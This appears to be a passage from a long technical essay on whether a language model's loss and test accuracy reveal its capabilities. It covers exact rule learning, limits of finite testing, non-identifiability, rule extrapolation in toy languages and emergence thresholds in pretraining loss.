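Transformers have both symmetries when they start from random weights and learn a task with two possible answers. Simpler multilayer networks have label symmetry and no initial preference among input positions, so swapping the left and right numbers leads to the same result. A learner with more symmetries generally has fewer built-in preferences, so it needs data to rule out more alternatives.

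After reading large amounts of text, a pretrained language model no longer treats symbols as interchangeable, and a sentence that defines "at least" contains more information about the rule than a random pair of numbers with its answer. The theorem proves that low average error on random examples is not enough to establish which rule a model has learned, but it leaves open whether a language model can learn the right one.

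### Choosing the examples

Learning the rule takes so many examples largely because they are chosen at random. For any linear classifier on d bits, there is a "teaching set" of at most 2d + 2 examples from which one particular learner, the maximum-margin classifier, recovers the rule exactly. This learner places the boundary between the two answers as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For two 20-bit numbers, d is 40, so 82 well-chosen examples are enough, compared with more than half a million random ones.

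Teaching sets are limited in practice because whoever builds one must already know the rule and fit the examples to the learner. A set that works for the maximum-margin classifier would probably work very badly for a multilayer network. More powerful learners also need larger teaching sets because they can represent more alternatives. Calculating the smallest set may not be feasible.

The training method can also be an obstacle. On examples that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent with cross-entropy loss moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, but sometimes extremely slowly. In simulations of the comparison task, gradient descent took a very long time to reach an exact rule, even on a good teaching set. With random examples, the maximum-margin classifier itself was often wrong. The number of examples it needed to be correct on every input grew exponentially with m, even when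 all of them came from the inputs closest to the boundary.

Training can even make an exact solution inexact. Guy Van den Broeck showed in 2023 that this can happen when researchers set a transformer's weights to solve a certain kind of logic problem exactly and then train it further on instances of that problem with the usual next-token objective. The cross-entropy loss still falls as the model gives higher probability to answers that are already right, so training keeps changing the weights, and those changes can cause errors on rare cases.

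### Does exactness matter?

Advocates of exact learning argue that developers should aim for correctness on every input when a task has strict rules, as logic and arithmetic do. One objection is that people also make mistakes in arithmetic, and nobody concludes that they cannot do it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which does not require perfection at any of them. It also predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman performance with errors that few humans would make.

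The objection is right that a capability does not require exactness. A model that fails on one random sum in a million can still add. The pattern of the errors matters more. Someone who understands "at least" may get any comparison wrong through inattention, but usually corrects the mistake on a second look. The model with the wrong rule fails on equal numbers however often it tries, so it lacks the capability to compare them. Its average error is still almost zero because equal numbers are rare among the inputs.

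Others argue that average performance is good enough in practice. Larger models and more benchmarks have brought advances that few people expected a decade ago, and the same approach may gradually remove the remaining mistakes, or even produce a teaching set by accident. Advocates of exact learning agree that this is possible, but argue that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable when a system has more power to act and an error could be catastrophic.

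How much average error matters also depends on how people use the system. An automated bookkeeper with the wrong rule might make 100 comparisons per job. If the numbers are random, a mistake is very unlikely. But if one comparison in a hundred involves equal numbers, 63% of jobs will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^100). A low average error on random numbers would badly mislead someone doing the second kind of job, who needs the error measured on the comparisons that occur in that work.

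Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving the strict part of a task to an ordinary program, such as a checker for formal proofs. The checker makes no logical errors, but a learned model still has to translate the question from everyday language into formal notation, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof does not answer the original question. For Goedel-Prover, a theorem-proving system from early 2025, reportedly 76% of translations were correct on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on others.

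### Failures in language models, old and new

Many examples of models failing at simple reasoning come from systems that developers have since replaced. GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test, for instance, disappeared with PaLM. In 2023, Honghua Zhang, Van den Broeck and colleagues reported an instructive failure in logic, also largely gone now, in an early transformer called BERT. Each problem consisted of some facts, some if-then rules and a query, such as whether "grumpy" follows from "frail" and "if frail then grumpy". BERT learned to solve simple problems generated by one program almost perfectly but failed on those generated by another, although both programs covered the same space of problems and produced a similar balance of answers.

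Written reasoning steps nearly removed this difference. In a later experiment, a ten-layer transformer trained on an endless supply of problems from one of the two programs learned to write out each new fact before answering. Its accuracy was 100% on 2,048 problems from that program and 99.9% on 2,048 from the other. A transformer that had to answer directly did much worse on both. The reasoning steps changed the task, because the model only had to learn to apply one rule at a time. The model was still not exact, since 99.9% accuracy means about two errors in 2,048 problems.

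It is harder to say how many other old failures remain. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, claims that developers have patched well-known failing prompts one at a time and that slightly altered versions still cause failures. If so, a correct answer to a famous trick question is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule behind it. More recently, *On the brittleness of large language models* (Turan, 2025) reported that models that perform impressively on hard problems make various kinds of error on the very basic task of deciding whether an element belongs to a set.

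IMSI's *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mathematics institute's account of a talk by Dale Schuurmans of Google DeepMind, distinguishes knowing of a method from knowing how to carry it out. His example was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network. Text contains many descriptions of the algorithm, so a model can have a low loss on them without being able to run it on a new network. This does not show that the newest models fail at any particular simple task, because models change within months.

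### What finite testing can certify

Testing whether a finished model has a capability is much like the learner's problem, because the tester can ask only a limited number of questions but wants to draw a conclusion about all possible ones. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows when this is possible for a black-box tester, who sees a model's answers but not its internal workings. The tester may choose each question based on earlier answers and may know the whole family of tasks in advance.

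Average performance is comparatively easy to measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random questions are enough to estimate a model's error rate on one distribution to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on the model's size or design, but the method requires a clear score for each answer. Aiyer, Moran and Saho (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, point out that test error is well defined and reliable for classification, but that for models with open-ended output it is unclear which metrics are appropriate and whether finite samples can measure them.

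People usually use a model in many environments, such as different subjects or groups of users. If m environments have nothing in common, the tester can do little better than test each one separately, and the number of questions grows in proportion to m/ε², where ε is the permitted error of each estimate. If the environments overlap, the tester can use one set of questions for all of them. The tester draws the questions from a shared pool with distribution q and, for each environment, weights each result by p(z)/q(z), where p(z) and q(z) are the frequencies of question z in the environment and in the pool. A question that is twice as common in the environment as in the pool counts double. The weighted average estimates the model's error rate in that environment.

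Large weights make the estimate unstable, because a few results then dominate the average. Wu and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average of (p/q)² over the pool, minus 1. They choose the pool so that the largest divergence across the environments is as small as possible, and call that value V. The number of questions needed for all m environments is then at most proportional to

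(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If each of 1,000 environments consists of a different half of the same pool, with all its questions equally likely, no weight exceeds 2 and V is at most 1. The tester then needs roughly 500 times fewer questions than with separate tests, apart from constant factors. The dependence on V is unavoidable for a broad class of natural testing methods, though it remains open whether it is unavoidable for all. The method even extends to some infinite families of environments, provided that a finite selection approximates all of them.

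Wu and colleagues study exact correctness instead, asking how many of the 2^n possible n-bit questions a model gets wrong. The models are Boolean circuits of limited size, which are networks of simple logic gates. The researchers prove that no black-box tester that asks T questions can estimate the number of failures to within M, with a success rate of at least two thirds for every such circuit, if T × (2M + 1) is at most 2^(n−2).

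The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. Under the stated condition, the tester's questions have at most a one-quarter chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, both models give the same correct answers, so any estimate the tester makes is off by more than M for one of them. The flawed model is easy to build because it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block.

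For questions of 40 bits, the length of two 20-bit numbers, even 137 million tests cannot reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one with 2,001 failures. The flawed circuit's average error is still almost zero, because it fails on only about two in a billion of the 1.1 trillion possible questions. The theorem is a worst-case result. Training may rarely produce models whose failures lie in an arbitrary block, and a tester who suspects a particular weakness can test for it directly. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks and transformers but have not proved them.

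A tester who already knows something about a model may need only a few questions to confirm that it computes exactly the right function. For example, a parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd, and two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that the model computes some parity function, a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering 20 random questions correctly. If the tester knows that the model follows either "at least" or "greater than", one question about a pair of equal numbers is enough.

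## Can two models with the same loss have different capabilities?

A learner that trains on random pairs of numbers will eventually see an equal pair, and the answer for that pair shows whether the rule is "at least" or "greater than". If the data source never produced equal pairs, both rules would have exactly the same loss, and no amount of data would show which was right. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that neither the data nor the loss can distinguish between models that behave differently. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models inherently have this problem, so two of them can both reach the lowest possible loss and still differ in what they can do.

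### Prompts that never occur in training

For every possible beginning of a text, a language model that writes from left to right has a set of probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence between the true distribution of texts, p, and the model, q, is a sum over these beginnings:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) × KL( p(next | c) ‖ q(next | c) ),

where p(c) is the probability that a text begins with c. If no text ever begins with c, then p(c) is zero and the term disappears, whatever the model writes after c. There isn't even a correct continuation to compare it with, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. The model will still write something if a user types c.

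Two models can therefore both have zero excess risk and still disagree on every such prompt. More training text cannot distinguish them, because none of it shows what follows c. The four-digit sums in the earlier addition example are such prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed that very different models can reach zero training error, which led researchers to ask why training usually finds one that generalizes. Reizinger and colleagues want researchers to ask a similar question about models that have also reached the lowest possible loss on fresh data. They call this the saturation regime, a term that Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*.

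### Keeping one rule after breaking another

Reizinger and colleagues tested their argument on a toy language whose only strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The first rule of the language is that a string has as many a's as b's, and the second is that no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training, but a model can still satisfy the first rule by adding bb. Keeping one rule when the prompt has broken the other is called rule extrapolation.

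They trained a five-layer transformer on all strings of the language up to a length of 256 and tested it on prompts of eight letters. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight a's and b's, only five can begin a valid string (aaaaaaaa, aaaabbbb and the three in between). The other 251 never began a training string. Averaged over 20 seeds, the model completed 43.7% of these impossible prompts so that the whole string had equal numbers of a's and b's.

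They also trained two altered versions on extra sequences that began with impossible prompts. These sequences always had one a or one b too many in the adversarial version, and as many a's as b's in the helpful version. The additional loss covered only the part after the first eight letters, so neither version learned to produce the impossible prompts.

| Training | Loss on valid strings | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers, mean (%) | Range over runs (%) |
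|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7 | 33.9–62.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 0.0199 | 83 | 63.4–100 |

The three losses differ slightly, although Reizinger and colleagues treat them as equal, and the models with lower loss extrapolated better. The loss has no term for the impossible prompts, but the extra sequences may also have made the network better or worse at counting in valid strings, which would change the loss.

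In a follow-up, a transformer extrapolated better than two networks with lower loss. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) trained several types of network on the same language without any extra sequences. The transformer had a loss of 0.022 and kept the equal-numbers rule on 66% of impossible prompts. An LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and Mamba (a newer alternative to the transformer) both had a loss of 0.019 but kept the rule on only 38% and 30%. Choosing every token at random would give 15%. These are the best accuracies from each run, so the 66% is not comparable with the earlier 43.7%.

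Which model does better depends on the language. When valid strings consisted of b's followed by an even number of a's, the LSTM followed the even-number rule on all impossible prompts and the transformer on only 7%. But the transformer also followed it on only 16% of ordinary prompts, so much of its failure came from not learning the rule at all. That barely affected its average loss, which was only 0.002 higher than the LSTM's.

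### In-context learning

In natural text, almost any sequence of words has a nonzero probability. If every sequence does, only one set of predictions reaches the lowest loss. Reizinger and colleagues therefore make a second argument about models whose loss is close to the minimum but above it.

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Marie Curie was", a model with this ability continues with a nationality. Xie and colleagues showed how this ability could arise from ordinary text. They assumed that a hidden Markov model generates each training document by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token from each. Each document also has a hidden concept, which sets the probabilities of the hidden Markov model. Under some further assumptions, a predictor that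 knows the exact distribution p of these documents answers correctly once the prompt contains enough examples.

Reizinger and colleagues prove that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to p and still answer wrongly. For any ε > 0 and any sufficiently large number n of examples, there is a distribution qₙ with KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ ε whose most likely answer to prompts with n examples is wrong. They construct qₙ by copying p and changing only the answers to those prompts. They average the probabilities of the two most likely answers, then make the former runner-up slightly more likely. If the right answer had 80% and the runner-up 10%, both now have about 45%, with the runner-up slightly ahead.

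This change barely increases the loss. At worst, it roughly halves the probability of the right answer, which adds at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on each affected document. Such documents are also rare, because a document has the form of a prompt only if a separator, such as a line break, appears at exactly the right place after each of the n examples. If the chance of this is at most c each time, with c below 1, the whole pattern has a probability of at most cⁿ. The KL divergence is then at most about 0.69 × cⁿ, which is less than a millionth of a nat for c = ½ and n = 20.

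Because qₙ differs from p only for prompts with exactly n examples, it can still learn from n + 1. This limitation is minor, because the same change could cover all larger numbers of examples, whose probabilities form a geometric series with a small sum. A more important limitation is that long runs of neatly separated examples are exponentially rare in this model of text. Real text is full of lists, tables and exercises with answers, so a model that could not learn from examples would probably have a noticeably higher loss.

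### Same predictions, different weights

Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with different weights, yet behave differently after further training. Reizinger and colleagues call this parameter non-identifiability. Their main evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied models like BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides.

Liu and colleagues generated the training text themselves, using a random grammar, a hidden Markov model or a small language model called OPT, so that they would know the lowest possible loss. For the grammar text, it was 3.196 nats. They then measured what the networks had learned, mostly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. For the grammar text, the probe had to identify which of 50 grammatical symbols had produced a sentence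 or part of it.

Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. In one set of runs, it rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the hidden Markov text. Larger networks were also more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.

Liu and colleagues also trained a network with 235 million parameters to keep its pretraining loss low while making the probe fail. Its loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 after normal training, but probe accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.1% on one task and from 49.2% to 42.3% on another. On the second task, accuracy was lower than with a normally trained network of 9 million parameters. They then gave the probe the true probabilities of the hidden words instead of a network's activations. A model with these probabilities as its activations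 would have the lowest possible loss, but the probe's accuracy was only 71.2% on the first task and 39.7% on the second.

The advantage of larger networks is puzzling at first because a large network can compute exactly the same function as a small one. Arranging four copies of a simple layer's weight matrix in a two-by-two block and halving every entry doubles the layer's width. Every activation then appears twice, and the halving cancels out the duplication. Extra layers with output weights of zero pass their input on unchanged. Liu and colleagues worked out a version of this for transformers. Training the large network could have produced such a copy, with an equally good loss, but it produced a different solution. In one comparison on the grammar text, probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% with size while the loss stayed almost the same. These figures are probe accuracies, although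 Reizinger and colleagues describe the difference as one after fine-tuning (further training of the whole network).

Liu and colleagues attribute the preference to flatness. Even at the minimum, the weights keep moving a little because the next batch of text is unpredictable. They prove that the weights drift towards flatter (less sharp) solutions when the steps are very small and the minimum's shape meets certain assumptions. In the comparison by size, their measure of sharpness fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose. But flatness is not a reliable guide in general, since Nakai and colleagues found that its relation to the generalization gap reversed between settings.

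These results are from 2022 and come from artificial text and networks of up to 730 million parameters. They also provide little evidence about what a model can do when prompted, because networks at the exact minimum of the loss make the same predictions on all text that can occur. The networks differ in how easily a classifier can extract a fact from their activations, so the results are more relevant to what developers can add through further training.

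### Inductive bias

If the loss doesn't determine how a model completes impossible prompts, something else must explain why the ordinary transformers so often followed the equal-numbers rule. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, which is whatever makes training produce one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. The network's design, the optimizer and the initial weights can all contribute.

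Every learner needs some bias of this kind, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. David Wolpert published a well-known version in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to all but two of a set of yes-or-no questions. Four rules fit the answers it has seen, one for each possible pair of remaining answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both answers right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the fourth. Its average accuracy across the four rules is 50%, the same as guessing.

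This calculation counts only questions outside the training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorems are designed to exclude a learner's ability to reproduce its training data, because including it could give misleading results. For most questions, more data reduces the number of unseen cases, but prompts with probability zero never enter the training set.

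The theorems also treat all rules as equally likely, and most possible rules are tables of answers with no pattern. The world seems more regular. Reizinger and colleagues cite Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that real data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks favour such data even before training. However, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) adjusted one component of the transformer to suit particular datasets and found that different tasks benefited from different biases.

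Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem, the underdetermination of theory by evidence. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds examined later. Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

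Mészáros and colleagues express the preference for simplicity through an ideal learner, which gives each possible explanation of the training data an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. They build on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses similar weights, but in his theory the data eventually outweigh them and the predictions converge on the truth. With impossible prompts, several explanations fit the training data no matter how much there is, so the initial weights continue to affect the answer. Program length also depends on the programming language, so Goodman's difficulty returns, although changing the language changes K by at most a fixed amount.

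Some evidence suggests that real transformers behave like this. While learning the toy language, a transformer first favoured all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed them down to those with equal numbers of each. Mészáros and colleagues regard the ordering rule as the simpler of the two, so this is what we would expect from a preference for simplicity.

Still, the term "inductive bias" mostly labels what remains unexplained. The ideal learner cannot be computed, and none of this work derives the 43.7% figure from the network's design. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that most measures of complexity are hard to apply and too coarse to distinguish architectures, and that choosing an architecture for a dataset is still largely trial and error.

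### From possible models to trained ones

The argument proves that loss does not logically determine capability, but not that ordinary training produces models with equal loss and very different capabilities. The proof about in-context learning treats a model as a table of probabilities in which a few entries can change without affecting the rest. A real network computes all its predictions with the same weights, so changing how it completes one prompt usually affects how it completes others, including prompts that do occur in training.

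In the toy experiment, Reizinger and colleagues obtained scores of 0% and 83% only by adding training data about impossible prompts. Scores in the ordinary runs varied widely, from 34% to 63%, but did not overlap with those of either altered version. Anyone can also tell which kind of model they have by entering an impossible prompt, whereas Goodman's observers have to wait for the date to pass.

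More routine changes to training can also make loss a less reliable guide to performance, though the effect is smaller. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a standard setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better on downstream tasks. But some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups, some models did worse than others with higher loss.

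In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce different capabilities in models with the same loss. Pretraining text comes from many sources, and the loss is an average over them. The final weights may be close to the best weights for each source, or they may be a compromise far from all of them. The Nexus method favours the first outcome. It takes several small trial steps on successive batches and uses their combined displacement for the real update, which encourages weights at which different batches produce similar gradients.

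Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters using AdamW, a standard optimizer, with and without Nexus. The loss was 1.602 with Nexus and 1.606 without it. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 40.3% with Nexus and 37.1% without it. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, accuracy was 59% with Nexus and 44% without it.

The large gain on GSM8K disappeared when the size of the update steps decreased on a different schedule during training. The losses were then 1.528 with Nexus and 1.526 without it, and the GSM8K scores were 59% and 60%. Nexus still raised the average score from 41.0% to 43.4%, but it raised the MATH score by 9 points and lowered the BBH score by almost 7. The evidence is therefore stronger for a modest average improvement than for a gain on any one test.

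In the first comparison, Nexus also reduced the loss on a separate collection of text by 0.012 nats, three times as much as it reduced the pretraining loss. The loss on other text therefore reflected some of the difference between the models. Chen and colleagues had to design a method to produce this difference. When they compared two existing optimizers, AdamW and Muon, the two had almost the same average benchmark loss at any given pretraining loss.

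## How well does pretraining loss track capabilities in practice?

When developers train standard models on the same text, pretraining loss predicts scores on many tasks well, and better than parameter count does. Researchers who wanted models with equal loss but different capabilities usually had to take unusual steps to get them.

### One curve for three sizes

A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less can reach the same loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models also do equally well on tasks. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They then evaluated the models on 12 datasets, six in English and six in Chinese, with tasks including general knowledge, reading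 comprehension, examinations and math problems.

Du and colleagues trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and plotted each copy's score on each task against its loss. For each task, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, two models with a loss of about 2.0 had indistinguishable scores.

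The result also held across 28 smaller models, each measured at the end of its own training run. These had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Published figures for Meta's Llama models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly followed a common curve too. The exception was the first tenth of the largest model's training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

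On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. Loss falls and scores rise throughout training, and any two quantities that change steadily over time correlate strongly, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the overlap of the three models' curves. The largest model had over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its scores could easily have been different at the same loss.

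Du and colleagues explain why the overlap was not guaranteed. Scores depend on a model's loss on the specific correct answers, and for unfamiliar kinds of text that loss could depend on factors other than average loss, such as the model's size.

The overlap is also surprising because a rare skill barely changes the average loss. A possible explanation is that models trained on the same text learn things in roughly the same order. A loss of 2.0 would then indicate how far a model had progressed, and therefore which skills it was likely to have, even if those skills had almost no effect on the loss.

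### The text matters more than the design

Du and colleagues trained only one kind of network. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared several kinds, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models. For each copy, they measured the loss on general text and the test loss, which is the loss on the right answers to a set of questions. The two losses were related by a formula that they call a loss-to-loss scaling law:

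test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses such a model can reach on the text and on the answers, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of training at a time and checked whether the new models still fell on the old curve.

Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually moved it only slightly, but changing the pretraining text moved it a lot. The table compares Mamba with Llama, a standard transformer, after about 8 billion training tokens. All the models have about 420 million parameters. MMLU is a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

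| Pretraining text | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same source | Average test loss on five tasks | Test loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
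| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

When trained on the same text, the two designs differ by at most 0.16 in average test loss. Replacing FineWeb-Edu with another source raises that loss by 0.64 to 0.87. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on text like their own training data (2.75, compared with 2.90 for the FineWeb-Edu models), but they do much worse on the tasks. Ranking the models by this loss would therefore give the wrong order for task performance.

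The match between model designs is imperfect. Mamba and Llama models both had a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu, but on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, Mamba's test loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73.

Test loss can also fall predictably while accuracy stays at chance. Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though it assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers and the formula fitted its test loss there as well as it did on other tasks. If a capability requires reliably beating a baseline, Mamba did not have this one, and the good fit to its test loss does not show when it would gain it.

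### The perplexity-capability correspondence

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) generalized these findings into a principle they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. Under this principle, models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of 7.4.

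They assume this principle in their own study of how to choose between model designs by training very small models, some with only 4 million parameters. If the principle holds, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every capability with less compute, so a researcher could choose the better design without testing capabilities.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues made one small check of whether the placement of a transformer's normalization layers changes how accuracy relates to loss. These layers keep the size of the activations under control and can go before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The researchers trained both versions with 4 million to 134 million parameters and plotted accuracy against loss for several tasks. Both versions followed the same trend.

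This check could only include tasks on which tiny models already show some skill, such as ARC-Easy. The principle is also broader than the evidence for it, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues mostly compared losses on right answers, and two models with similar test loss may still differ in accuracy.

Loss does not always track downstream performance in larger models. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a pre-norm transformer with Keel, the paper's own design. At one learning rate, the pre-norm model had a slightly lower training loss, but Keel did better on downstream tasks. The paper also reports a mismatch between loss and performance for a wide 64-layer network and a narrow 256-layer one trained on the same 250 billion tokens.

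The evidence on weight decay also conflicts. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that weight decay sometimes affected downstream performance at similar loss, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried two values and found no effect on the relation between losses. They do mention that one training method, which starts with a shallow network and gradually adds layers, markedly changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

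Liu and colleagues' contrary results are less of a concern because they come from networks close to the lowest possible loss, and Du and colleagues point out that large language models are usually far from it. Overall, pretraining loss seems to be a good approximate guide to capabilities for ordinary models trained on the same text. A small difference in loss between two unusual designs is weak evidence about which can do more.

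### Flat until 2.2

On eight of Du and colleagues' datasets, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. These four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at around 25% until then and rose steadily as the loss fell further.

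The threshold was about the same for all four, although they differ in language and answer format. Du and colleagues suspect difficulty is the reason. RACE, a reading test, has the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, but scores on it rose from the beginning. The model can find the answers to RACE questions in a passage it has just read.

Accuracy counts each answer to a multiple-choice question as either right or wrong, so it might not show gradual progress. To test this, Du and colleagues also used two continuous measures on MMLU and C-Eval. One was the probability the model gave the right option, which also began to improve only near the threshold. The other was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each of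 four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

The Brier score improved while the loss was above 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Such an improvement need not mean that the model has become better at identifying the right answer. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average if the right answers are spread evenly across four options. It can halve this score by giving every option equal probability. Other researchers dispute whether such thresholds depend on the metric or on the seed, but in these experiments the threshold remained when performance was measured continuously.

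Du and colleagues therefore propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with lower pretraining loss have and models with higher loss lack. Size then matters only because larger models reach a lower loss. If the amount of training text is fixed, a scaling law can convert the loss at which an ability appears into the model size needed to reach it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest possible loss is 1.7, that a model with 1 billion parameters reaches 2.5, and that the excess over 1.7 is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.3. To reach a threshold of 2.2, the excess has to fall from 0.8 to 0.5, which takes (0.8/0.5)^(1/0.3), or about 4.8, billion parameters. If the threshold were 2.1 instead, the model would need about 10 billion parameters. An error of 0.1 in the threshold would therefore change the estimated model size by about a factor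 of two.

The value of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokenizer. A tokenizer that divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens gives a higher loss per token, so a model from another family with a loss of 2.2 may have a quite different level of skill.

### What an analyst above the threshold can know

Suppose an analyst has many models trained on this text, with losses between 2.8 and 2.3, and all of them score about 25% on MMLU. Loss reliably predicts capability within this range, so she can correctly predict that another model with a loss of 2.4 will also score about 25%, whether it has 1 billion parameters or 30 billion.

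She wants to know what a model with a loss of 2.0 will be able to do. A curve that starts to rise at 2.2, one that starts to rise at 1.9, and one that never rises all fit her data equally well. More models with losses above 2.3 would not help her choose between the curves, because all three are flat there. If she extends her trend, she will wrongly predict 25%.

None of Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four difficult datasets. A researcher who had only those models would have seen performance barely change on any of the four.

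Test results from a model with a loss of 2.0 apply to later models of any size that reach the same loss on the same text. But it is still difficult to predict what models with a loss below 2.0 can do. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability, and they add that larger models may or may not have further thresholds.

Models with equal loss on equal data may well have equal capabilities, but this doesn't tell us which capabilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached. Much of the disagreement about loss comes from treating these two points as one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues say that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance. They recommend loss to researchers who want to improve a model rather than predict what it will do.

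Forecasts of the loss itself also become less reliable the further they extend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of small models. The fits agreed close to the data but diverged at larger scales, because they gave very different estimates of the lowest possible loss. They could not detect the law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, and it was accurate only when they tried 256.

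### How often does a simple curve fit?

Most tasks do not have to behave like MMLU. If scores follow a simple curve from the start, a forecaster can extend it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed such a curve for a model's average error rate:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL),

where L is the loss on general text and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. From a few cheaper runs, they predicted the average error of their largest model to within 1 percentage point, although that model took 20 times as much computation to train as all those runs together.

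Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over 17 tasks, chosen from a list of 46. They included a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points or more above chance. That is a sensible way to study steady improvement, but it excludes every task on which small models fail completely. The researchers also acknowledge that errors on individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

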